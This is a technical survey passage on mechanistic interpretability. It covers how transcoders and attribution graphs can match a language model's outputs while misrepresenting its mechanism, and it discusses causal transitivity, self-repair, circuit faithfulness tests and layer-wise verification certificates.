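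Agreement can be much higher on narrow prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied small Qwen models that manage an AI agent's stored memories. They report that a replacement model for the smallest, Qwen-3 0.6B, matched that model's most likely token 98.7% of the time. The prompts stop partway through a fixed format, so few answers are plausible. In one task, the next word has to be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Small errors probably change the choice much less often here than in ordinary text. The figure is comparable with Ameisen and colleagues' 50% only if the replacement model ran without error corrections, which make agreement nearly perfect by construction.

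This high agreement did not mean that the graphs had found the features that matter. Mao and colleagues removed the ten main features the graphs identified for each task and compared the effect with removing random features from the same layers. In Qwen-3 0.6B, the extra effect on the probability of the model's answer was 0.004 for extracting facts and 0.012 for answering from memory, neither distinguishable from zero. It was substantial only for choosing among the four actions, at 0.259.

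### Training for agreement across the whole model

An obvious remedy is to train all the transcoders together so that the whole replacement model agrees with the original. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations describe trying this on the small language model GPT-2. They started with per-layer transcoders that already reconstructed each MLP fairly well and trained them further on the final predictions. The predictions became more accurate, with the KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, while the reconstruction error hardly changed. But the features did not account for more of the computation, as the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The researchers did not pursue the method, though they thought a different balance between the two training goals might work better.

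The same report found that adding a direct linear path from each transcoder's input to its output lowered reconstruction error but did not generally improve the replacement score. The direct path also passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the path carries counts toward lowering reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from features counts toward the replacement score.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) presents a training method that feeds activations from the original model into the remaining layers of the replacement model, and vice versa, and penalises differences in the final predictions. Each layer can come from either model, so an 18-layer model would allow 262,144 combinations. Training on these mixtures exposes transcoders to activations that earlier transcoders have altered, which layer-by-layer training does not do.

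Training on the final output can make transcoders overfit that objective and hold up less well under other tests, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their own method, applied to a four-layer language model, uses no transcoders. It splits the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that sum to the original weights, and estimates which pieces matter for each input. Training then requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or fully removed, including combinations chosen by an adversarial search to do the most damage. The method therefore makes interventions part of training rather than a later check, and it covers attention as well as MLPs.

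When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, their method made more accurate predictions than standard transcoders with a similar number of active parts. It no longer had a clear lead when they trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives, but unlike the transcoders, it did not overfit.

When the whole model ran with only the pieces that the method marks as relevant, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The protection against adversarial removal was limited. After a 20-step search for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25, at which point the predictions had almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, so it remains unclear how much of this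 failure counts against the explanation.

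## Why true cause-and-effect steps may not form a chain

An attribution graph can have a correct arrow from A to B and a correct arrow from B to C even though A has no overall effect on C. People who read the graph by following its arrows would naturally conclude otherwise. Suppose B = A and C = B − A. Raising A by 1 raises B by 1, and raising B by 1 while A stays the same raises C by 1. But if A goes up and B follows, C stays at 0, because A also lowers C directly and the two effects cancel.

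Three quantities keep the routes apart. Let C(a, b) be the value of C when A is a and B is b, and let B(a) be the value B takes by itself when A is a. When A changes from a to a′:

- The total effect is C(a′, B(a′)) − C(a, B(a)). A changes and B responds.
- The direct effect is C(a′, B(a)) − C(a, B(a)). A changes but B keeps its old value.
- The indirect effect is C(a, B(a′)) − C(a, B(a)). C still receives the old A, but B takes the value that the new A would give it.

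If A rises from 0 to 1 in the example, the direct effect is −1, the indirect effect is +1 and the total effect is 0. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because C is a sum of separate contributions, but they may not when C has a different form. For example, if B still equals A but C is 1 only when A and B are both 1, the total effect is 1. The direct and indirect effects are both 0, because C stays at 0 when only one of its inputs changes.

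### The boulder and the dog bite

Philosophers call causation transitive if, whenever A causes B and B causes C, A also causes C. David Lewis built this into an influential theory in 1973. On that theory, one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and a chain of such dependences is enough for causation. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) shows why chains seemed necessary. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee does not. The death does not depend on the trainee's shot, yet the shot clearly caused it. Lewis's theory correctly counts the shot as a cause, because the bullet's flight depends on the shot and the death depends on the bullet's flight.

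Linking true causal steps can also lead to the wrong conclusion in other cases. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. In a case from Michael McDermott, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand. The terrorist therefore presses a detonator with the left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press and the press caused the explosion, but few people would say that the bite caused the explosion.

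Hitchcock writes both stories as equations and finds that they fail for different reasons. The boulder affects the hiker's survival by two routes, creating the danger and prompting the duck, and these cancel. The dog bite affects the explosion by only one route. Let the press be 0 if the terrorist does not press the button, 1 if he uses his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. The bite changes the press from 1 to 2, but the explosion depends only on whether the press is 0. A chain with a single route can fail this way only if the middle step has at least three possible values. Features in a neural network can take many values, so the same failure can easily occur there. For example, raising a feature from 5 to 7 makes no difference to a later feature that responds only to whether the first is above 3.

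In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Ned Hall tries to save transitivity by limiting where it applies. He separates dependence from production, in which one event helps to bring about another, and holds that only production is transitive. Suppose heavy rain in April stops a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, because without it there would have been no forest left to burn, but the rain did not help to produce the fire. Hall's distinction handles the boulder case well, since ducking only removes a threat to the hiker. It handles the dog bite less well, because an unbroken series of events seems to run from the bite through the left hand to the bomb.

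In *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens propose a different restriction, that an event and its absence cannot both cause the same result. Without the bite, the terrorist would have pressed the button with the right hand and the bomb would still have exploded. If the bite counted as a cause of the explosion, its absence would have counted equally, so the restriction excludes the bite.

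The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* uses an example that shows why checking each link is not enough. A switch sends power to either the left or the right bulb of a lamp, and either bulb lights the room. One person flips the switch to the right, and another turns on the power. The flip determines which bulb lights the room, but it doesn't cause the room to be lit. If the left bulb is broken, the flip does cause it, because the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Everything between the switch and the right bulb is the same in both cases, so inspecting those links can't show whether the flip caused the room to be lit.

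Hitchcock tests a whole route, rather than each link, by holding every intermediate variable that lies only on other routes at its actual value, changing the starting point, and seeing whether the end changes. If it does, the route is active, which is enough for causation. With the supervisor held at "did not shoot", the victim survives without the trainee's shot, so that route is active. The boulder and dog-bite examples have no active route. In the arithmetic example, the direct route from A to C is active even though A's total effect is zero, so the test does not measure total effect.

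The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose we add a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head. If we hold the boulder there but suppose it never fell, the hiker sees nothing coming, does not duck, and dies. The route through ducking is now active, which suggests that the boulder saved the hiker after all. Hitchcock replies that a boulder appearing in mid-air is too far-fetched to belong in the model. Researchers who edit activations face a similar choice about which possibilities to include, because they can easily create combinations that a network would never reach by itself.

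### When no single part seems to matter

Redundancy causes the opposite failure. Suppose C is 1 if A or B is 1, and both are. Removing only one of them leaves C at 1, but removing both sets it to 0. Someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although C depends entirely on the two of them.

In the philosophers' version, two people throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. Beckers and Vennekens think each throw is intuitively a cause, though the shattering depends on neither. Jonathan Schaffer calls this view individualism and contrasts it with collectivism, on which only the two throws together are a cause.

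Hitchcock's route test misses these causes too, so he describes a weaker version. It allows other variables to be changed before A is tested, as long as everything after A on its route keeps the same value. Setting B to 0 leaves C at 1, and removing A then changes C to 0. An experimenter would apply this by disabling the backup before testing the part.

Another approach is to start with everything off and restore one part at a time. If either A or B is enough to turn C on, restoring either one alone will do so. But if C needs both, restoring one does nothing, while removing one from the working system turns C off. Testing in both directions therefore catches both arrangements, but it still misses some others. For example, if C is on whenever at least two of three parts are on, C stays on when one part is removed from the full system and stays off when one part is added to an empty system.

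### What an edge, a path and an ablation measure

The usual interpretability measurements correspond to different effects. In the table, A is 1 in the example where B = A and C = B − A.

| Measurement | What it measures | Result for A's effect on C |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution edge from A to C | Direct effect, with other features held fixed | −1 |
| Path from A through B to C | Indirect effect along that path | +1 |
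| Ablation of A | Total effect of removing A, with later parts free to respond | 0 |

The signed contributions of all the paths add up to the total effect if every part responds in proportion to its input. Features in a language model have thresholds, so their sum is only an approximation. The influence score described in the previous section also ignores the signs. Here C receives +1 from B and −1 from A, so A and B each supply half of C's input in absolute terms, and A supplies all of B's. The influence of A on C is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the highest possible score, even though removing A would leave C unchanged.

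Researchers use the word "indirect" in two ways. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the standard experiment, activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on a prompt, replaces one component's activation with the value it takes on an altered prompt, and measures how the output changes. They call the result an indirect effect because they treat the component as a step between the prompt and the output. If the component is treated as the starting point, the same number is its total effect on the output.

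### Models that compensate for a missing part

If later parts of a model compensate for a removed component, the component's total effect will be smaller than its direct effect. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example in GPT-2, which the researchers tested on sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the recipient. Three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over, playing the same role as the assassin's supervisor.

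In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual prompts in a model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then compared the layer's direct contribution to the answer with the change in the final output. When they disabled an attention layer this way, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. The result is more surprising because the model was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by randomly switching off parts of a network.

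In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using general text instead of one narrow task. They found self-repair throughout, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. The final normalisation step could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect, because removing a head can make the residual stream smaller, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number. Small groups of neurons also contributed, since they normally counteract what the head writes and do so less when the head is gone.

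Self-repair can involve cancellation or redundancy. If a head adds 2 to an answer's score and later neurons respond by subtracting 1.5, the head's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 0.5. A graph could show this as a positive edge and a negative path. A backup head that stays inactive until another head fails is harder to see, because a graph of the original prompt would normally leave it out. Attribution graphs also hold attention and normalisation fixed, so they don't show repair that works through either one.

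Self-repair makes weak ablation results hard to interpret. Mao and colleagues found that removing the main features in their graphs had little effect. The features may not have mattered, or other parts of the model may have compensated for their removal.

More recently, Méloux and colleagues confirmed that a component's effect can vary widely between prompts of the same kind. They measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 on each prompt in a task that involves completing sentences with the right name. Estimates from a faster method based on gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each activation) varied even more relative to their average. Backups that take over on only some prompts would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary differences between the prompts.

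### Testing many parts at once

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that supposedly explains how a model does a task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, test a whole circuit at once. They run the model on a normal prompt, but every connection outside the circuit carries the value it would have on an altered prompt. For the sentence about Mary and John, the altered prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that the model no longer has a reason to prefer "Mary". If m is the model's performance in this test, b its normal performance and b′ its performance on the altered prompt, the score is

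(m − b′)/(b − b′)

If a model scores 4 normally, 0 on the altered prompt and 3.4 with only the circuit intact, the circuit gets 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of GPT-2's 32,491 connections. The test would detect a circuit that left out two redundant parts, or kept only one of two routes that cancel each other.

They also found that circuits could share most of their components with a trusted reference circuit and still differ in how well they reproduced the model's behaviour. The standard gradient method estimates each connection's importance from the slope at the normal prompt. That slope can be near zero where the output has levelled off, even if a large change would matter. Averaging the slope at five points between the altered and normal prompts produced more faithful circuits.

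A circuit can perform better without being a better explanation. Hanna and colleagues point out that choosing only the connections that help the model would raise performance but leave out those that work against the answer. They therefore rank connections by the size of their effect, regardless of sign.

A circuit can also score perfectly while leaving out a backup. If C is on when A or B is on, a circuit that contains only A reproduces C exactly. Finding B requires disabling the circuit and checking whether the rest of the model can still do the task. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about a toy network, reports that several candidate circuits scored perfectly on tests of the circuit itself. When the tests focused on the rest of the network, only one scored best, though versions of it with the same units but different connections remained tied.

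Wang and colleagues define a stricter test. They remove the same components from the circuit and the full model, and require the two to behave alike for every set of components removed. Their circuit has 26 heads, which allows about 67 million sets, so they tested only a sample.

The number of runs needed rises quickly for whole models. Testing each connection in GPT-2 exactly on 1,000 prompts takes about 65 million runs, by Méloux and colleagues' formula. The gradient method scores all the connections on a prompt with two forward passes and one backward pass, but it considers them one at a time. Testing connections in pairs would mean about 528 million combinations for each prompt, and would still miss a part with two backups. A search can look for damaging combinations without trying them all, but not finding one is weak evidence that none exists, as the longer search against Bushnaq and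 colleagues' decomposition showed.

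## Right outputs at every layer from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output on every input in the data, leaving no error for later layers to magnify, and still compute that output differently. Similarly, two programs can sort a list in different ways, and someone who sees only the sorted list can't tell which way was used. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that imitating a model one layer at a time should limit this problem, since two sorting programs that had to hold the same numbers in memory after every step would probably be the same program. Olah then builds a small example in which a transcoder learns a different mechanism anyway.

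### A memorised answer

The network in the example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs two units per number. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In the basic version, each number in a training input is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs, with a penalty that keeps few features active, learns almost exactly the same units as the original.

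Olah then replaces about 5% of the inputs with one fixed list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learns an extra feature that activates on p and writes p to the output. Its ordinary features for the first three numbers shift so that they stay off when p appears. The original network has no unit for p, so the transcoder has memorised p where the original network did not.

Suppose the extra feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. On p, it gives 3 − 2 = 1, so all three outputs are correct. One active feature has replaced three, which lowers the penalty. But if x₁ drops to 0.9, the original returns 0.9, 1 and 1, while the memorised feature alone gives 0.9 for all three.

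The difference shows up in the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. At p, each of the original's first three outputs responds only to its own input, whereas with the memorised feature each responds equally to all three of those inputs. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is only 0.58, even though the outputs at p are identical.

Memorised features appear only when the data contain a repeated input and the training penalises active features. Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise differences between the two Jacobians as well. Calculating a whole Jacobian for a large MLP would be very expensive, so the method uses a random direction v and compares how the two outputs respond to a small step that way:

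average over v of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

This average is proportional to the squared difference between the full tables. In the toy model, the extra penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly mixed.

Olah presents this as a preliminary result and describes two difficulties. A transcoder could artificially improve its Jacobian match by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which would change its Jacobian with little penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Real MLPs seem to spread one feature over several neurons that also serve other features, and their Jacobians include side effects of this sharing that an explanation should leave out.

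In real models the match is poor. For Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an MLP and its transcoder, and only about 0.05 for the features that do not resemble single neurons. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the match seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while an MLP can respond to changes in many more.

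The same researchers describe a language-model case that resembles Olah's. Their transcoders had separate features for individual sums, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5. Other work suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so one simple transformation handles many sums. The separate features give correct answers but don't capture that structure. The researchers propose replacing each MLP with a set of linear transformations, only a few of which are active at once. These matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better for the same number of active parts, though each transformation is harder to interpret.

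*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures the gap in a test model whose true mechanism is known. Its transcoder had a normalised squared error of only 0.01, but its features' write directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. Sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations instead of imitating a layer's computation, did worse on both measures.

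### Two steps replaced by a lookup

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to depart from the original, because their features can also write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, so there are 16 possible inputs. The first layer computes

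e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1),  g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and b and d are false, then e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If only one XOR is true, the sum inside the last ReLU is 0, so i is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight features, all reading the original inputs. Four each activated on one of the four combinations for which the answer is true, and the other four activated when an XOR was false. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the two steps, with the second layer reading only e, f, g and h.

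A simplified lookup shows how one step can do the work of two:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each term is 1 for one of the four true combinations and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Comparing outputs on the 16 inputs therefore cannot distinguish the lookup from the original, but an intervention can. Suppose a and c are true, b and d are false, and an experimenter sets e to 0 before the second layer runs. This changes i from 1 to 0 in the original, but i stays at 1 in the lookup because nothing there uses e.

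This also weakens Olah's argument from the sorting programs. A program could have the right numbers in memory after every step by using the initial list to look up each set of numbers, without using one step to compute the next.

### Why sparse training favours the shortcut

Training penalises a cross-layer feature mainly for being active, and much less for each additional layer it writes to. When the answer is true, the original network uses three units, such as e, g and i, but a single lookup feature can write the correct value for all three.

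Penalties often also depend on how much a feature writes, but they usually measure its output to all layers as one combined length. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the combined length is √N, whereas N separate features that each write such a vector to one layer would have a total length of N.

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use makes the difference larger. It passes each feature's size through tanh, which levels off at 1. A feature of size 2 has a penalty of about 0.96. If it also writes an equal amount to a second layer, its size rises to 2.83, but its penalty rises only to 0.99. A second feature of size 2 would add another 0.96.

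The paper's preferred remedy is to measure the length of the output to each layer separately and add up the lengths. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. That is unsurprising if the sum still goes through tanh, because the penalty levels off either way.

The Boolean example is unusually favourable to lookups. With two XORs, the lookup needs four units and the original network five. For the AND of ten XORs, the same kind of lookup would need 2^10 = 1,024 units and the two-step version 21. The paper acknowledges that lookups may be impractical for more complicated computations. But the penalty applies to active features, and when the answer is true, the lookup would still have only one active unit, compared with 11 in the two-step version. A transcoder with millions of features has room for many lookups of this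 size.

### Signs of skipping in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If cross-layer transcoders skip steps in language models, they should rely heavily on early features. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer version, which they also trained on all layers at once, had a similar number of active features in each layer.

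They then built attribution graphs for dozens of prompts in Gemma 2 2B and measured how much each layer's features contributed directly to the most likely next token. The contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with cross-layer transcoders.

Neither result shows that the model's own intermediate steps are missing. Cross-layer transcoders are designed partly to represent a feature once when several consecutive layers strengthen it, which also moves activity to earlier layers. The two sets of Gemma transcoders also came from different projects, so their training may explain some of the difference.

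In a more specific case, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph has one group of features for words related to selling and another for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which mostly connects the answer to features for individual words in the prompt.

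Someone reading the per-layer graph would conclude that the model combines general grammar with some memorised text. The cross-layer graph suggests that the model only memorised the licence. The suppression experiment, which worked on text the model could not have memorised, is good evidence that the model can use the verb features. But nobody knows what mechanism the model actually uses for this prompt, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph might be correct.

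Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two public cross-layer transcoders. Features that wrote more of their output to later layers tended to resemble single neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections do not follow the original computation. This evidence is also indirect, because a feature that several layers build together might also not resemble any single neuron.

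### What faithfulness requires

One objection to the Boolean example is that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, so the researchers should have looked for such inputs instead of comparing mechanisms. The simplified lookup does give wrong predictions on some inputs. If a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original gives 1 and the lookup gives 0.

Lange, one of the paper's authors, replied that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, but an accurate explanation of how one works would be false for the other. The objector answered that unfaithfulness matters only when it causes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

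The disagreement is partly about what people want an explanation for. Agreement on all inputs is enough for someone who only wants to predict a model's answers. Someone who plans to edit or monitor an intermediate step also needs to know that the step exists. In the Boolean network, a monitor for second-layer features in the transcoder would never detect any, although the original model's second layer is essential to its answer. Interventions on intermediate steps can therefore settle much of the dispute. They would also distinguish Lange's two multipliers, because changing a partial sum halfway through affects only the model that uses it.

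Another objection is that one layer can compute the Boolean function correctly, so it may not matter that the original model used two layers. Lange answers that a cross-layer transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that a one-step account can't show this when the model used two steps.

Critics also found the licence example less convincing, since it might show only that this transcoder missed one feature. Lange replies that the penalty encourages such omissions, so they are not isolated accidents. The penalty calculation supports this, but it doesn't measure how often the penalty changes an explanation. The paper has one detailed language-model case, and Lange says the team is working on more.

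### When almost any explanation fits

Intervention tests do not always identify the mechanism either. Researchers often start with a proposed algorithm and look for its variables inside a network. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of numbers, and assign some of those numbers to each variable. They then swap in one variable's numbers from a run on another input, as in activation patching, and convert the result back into activations. If the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts, they count the match as a success.

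In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it if the map between them is unrestricted. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and the algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in order. No two inputs can produce the same activations at any layer, and for every answer, each layer must have some setting of its activations that produces it.

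The last two conditions explain why the theorem holds. Because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can assign them the values the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, the map can convert the new values into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network only has to store the input and produce the required answer when given the right activations.

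Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with up to 410 million parameters, using the task of naming the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which represents the order of the names. Flexible maps matched the models to this algorithm almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights. Such models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map succeeded at every stage of training. The success of linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, followed the model's ability more closely.

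One response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think this is reasonable when there is evidence that the model stores the relevant information linearly, but they know of no principled way to choose a map otherwise. Some small networks store information in clearly non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

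Testing on different inputs is more informative. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it mostly failed. The new inputs have to differ in kind from the training examples, because the flexible maps had passed tests on unseen examples of the same kind.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this into a general answer. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any map matches the two, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens on unfamiliar inputs and after further training. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match. If the explanation is that the child compares the two items in each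 pair, we can predict that the child will succeed with arrows too. A map fitted only to shapes and faces may predict nothing about arrows.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match under interventions may not show where in the network a variable is. Locating it also requires each variable to correspond to its own separate part of the network.

Transcoders are much more restricted than these maps, since each feature reads and writes along fixed directions, but many of their features still vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders, each with a million features, from different random starting weights. Only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, which is roughly the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Checking which features recur is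 a simple way to find those that depend on chance. This check might not reveal a shortcut like the Boolean lookup, because the same penalty could lead both runs to learn it.

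## Certifying an interpretation layer by layer

Most of the tests described so far cover only the inputs that researchers try. Programs called neural network verifiers can prove statements about every input in a chosen set, even an infinite one. Researchers can therefore give each layer of an interpretation a contract, as engineers do with software components. Under the contract, if the layer's input lies in a particular set, the readable stand-in is guaranteed to stay close to the original.

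### A contract for one layer

Ladner and Althoff define such a guarantee for transcoders and sparse autoencoders. Let H be a set of activations that might reach an MLP. A transcoder T is δ-equivalent to the MLP on H if, for every h in H,

‖MLP(h) − T(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

The left-hand side is the largest error in any single coordinate of the output. For autoencoders, the definition compares h with its reconstruction.

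Checking a whole set can reveal faults that a check at one point misses. Olah's memorised feature is exact on the list it memorised. But if the first three numbers all drop from 1 to 0.9, the original network returns 0.9 for each, while the memorised feature gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. So no verifier could certify an error below 0.2 on a set that lets each number vary by 0.1. The contract still covers only outputs, so a stand-in with a different mechanism may meet it.

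To find a valid δ, the verifier analyzes the difference between the two networks as a single network. Suppose the original returns x, the stand-in returns 0.9x, and x lies between 0 and 10. Their separate output ranges, 0 to 10 and 0 to 9, show only that the difference lies between −9 and 10. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x, which is never more than 1.

Real networks also contain nonlinear functions, which the verifier replaces with a straight line and a band of possible error. For x between −1 and 3, for example, ReLU(x) always lies between 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. This turns the MLP and the transcoder into linear functions with error bands, so the verifier can subtract the linear parts and add up the bands. The resulting set contains every possible difference between the two, but usually some impossible ones too. A certified δ is therefore always valid, but a smaller δ might also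 be valid.

Ladner and Althoff estimate how loose the certified value is by searching for inputs that produce large errors. In the second layer of Llama 3.2 1B, with one word of a sentence replaced by a synonym, the search found a median worst error of 0.055 and the verifier certified 0.225. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the figures were 0.187 and 1.935. For each sentence, the smallest valid δ lies between the worst error found and the certified value.

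### Fitting the blocks together

For each block (an attention layer and its MLP), the verifier can also calculate a set that contains all the block's possible outputs. Ladner and Althoff propose that the contracts for separate blocks can be combined if each block's output set lies inside the input set used to verify the next block. This condition plays the same role as Q₁ ⇒ P₂ in the rule for running one function after another.

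Take two blocks that each handle a single number. The first block doubles its input x, and its stand-in returns 2x + 0.1, so its error is always 0.1. The second block and its stand-in are

f(y) = y/2 + 10 · ReLU(y − 2.5),  g(y) = y/2

They agree exactly when y is between 0 and 2.5, so a verifier can certify δ = 0 on that set.

| Inputs x | First block's outputs | Inside 0 to 2.5? | Second stand-in's largest error |
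|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Yes | 0 |
| 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 3 | No | 5 |

If x can reach 1.5, both local certificates remain valid, but they no longer support a claim about the whole. At x = 1.5, the first block outputs 3. Given that input, the second block returns 6.5, while its stand-in returns 1.5.

One could verify the second block on the larger set from 0 to 3. Containment would then hold, but the certified δ would rise from 0 to 5. Ladner and Althoff also suggest spending more computing time on a tighter output set. This helps only if the verifier overestimated the outputs, and here the first block does output 3. Finally, they suggest retraining blocks of the model itself so that their outputs stay within a smaller range.

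For a claim about the full replacement model, the input sets must also contain the stand-ins' outputs. At x = 1, the first stand-in outputs 2.1, which is outside a set from 0 to 2, even though that set contains all the original's outputs. If the sets are large enough, the layer-error bound limits the total error. In this example the limit is 0.05, because the second block halves the first stand-in's error of 0.1.

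### How far the certificates reach

Ladner and Althoff present this composition as a plan and have so far certified only individual layers. They took 1,000 sentences, reworded each in several ways, and recorded the activations that reached a given layer. The layer's input set for a sentence is the smallest box around these activations. They have not proved that this box contains every activation the earlier layers could produce. Proving containment from block to block would fill this gap.

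For GPT-2's autoencoders, the verifier certified an average error below 1 in the second layer, but the certified error grew in later layers. The worst errors found by searching grew too, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Autoencoders for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models showed the same trend. In GPT-2, transcoders generally had larger errors than autoencoders, as expected, since they approximate a computation rather than reconstruct an input.

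The researchers then retrained the autoencoder in GPT-2's seventh layer (layer 6, counting from 0) with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This verification-aware training reduced the certified error by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which should make the autoencoder easier to read. But the median certified error was still about 50, while the box for the median test sentence extended at most 0.7 from its centre in any coordinate. The certificate is valid, but it is too loose to show much about whether the autoencoder captures the differences between the rewordings.

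Another experiment let every coordinate vary by the same amount. The table gives the median certified error.

| Allowed change in each coordinate | Standard autoencoder | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Training improved the bound when the allowed changes were large but worsened it when they were tiny. The retrained autoencoder reconstructs ordinary activations less accurately, a common drawback of training for robustness.

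Rewording a sentence can also change many of the features a reader would use to interpret it. The verifier can prove that a feature stays among the 20 most active if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. Only 2 or 3 of the 20 leading features passed this test, even after retraining. Some of the others may never drop out in practice, since the test assumes the worst case for each feature separately. Even a perfectly accurate stand-in might lose features, because the model's own computation can change with the wording.

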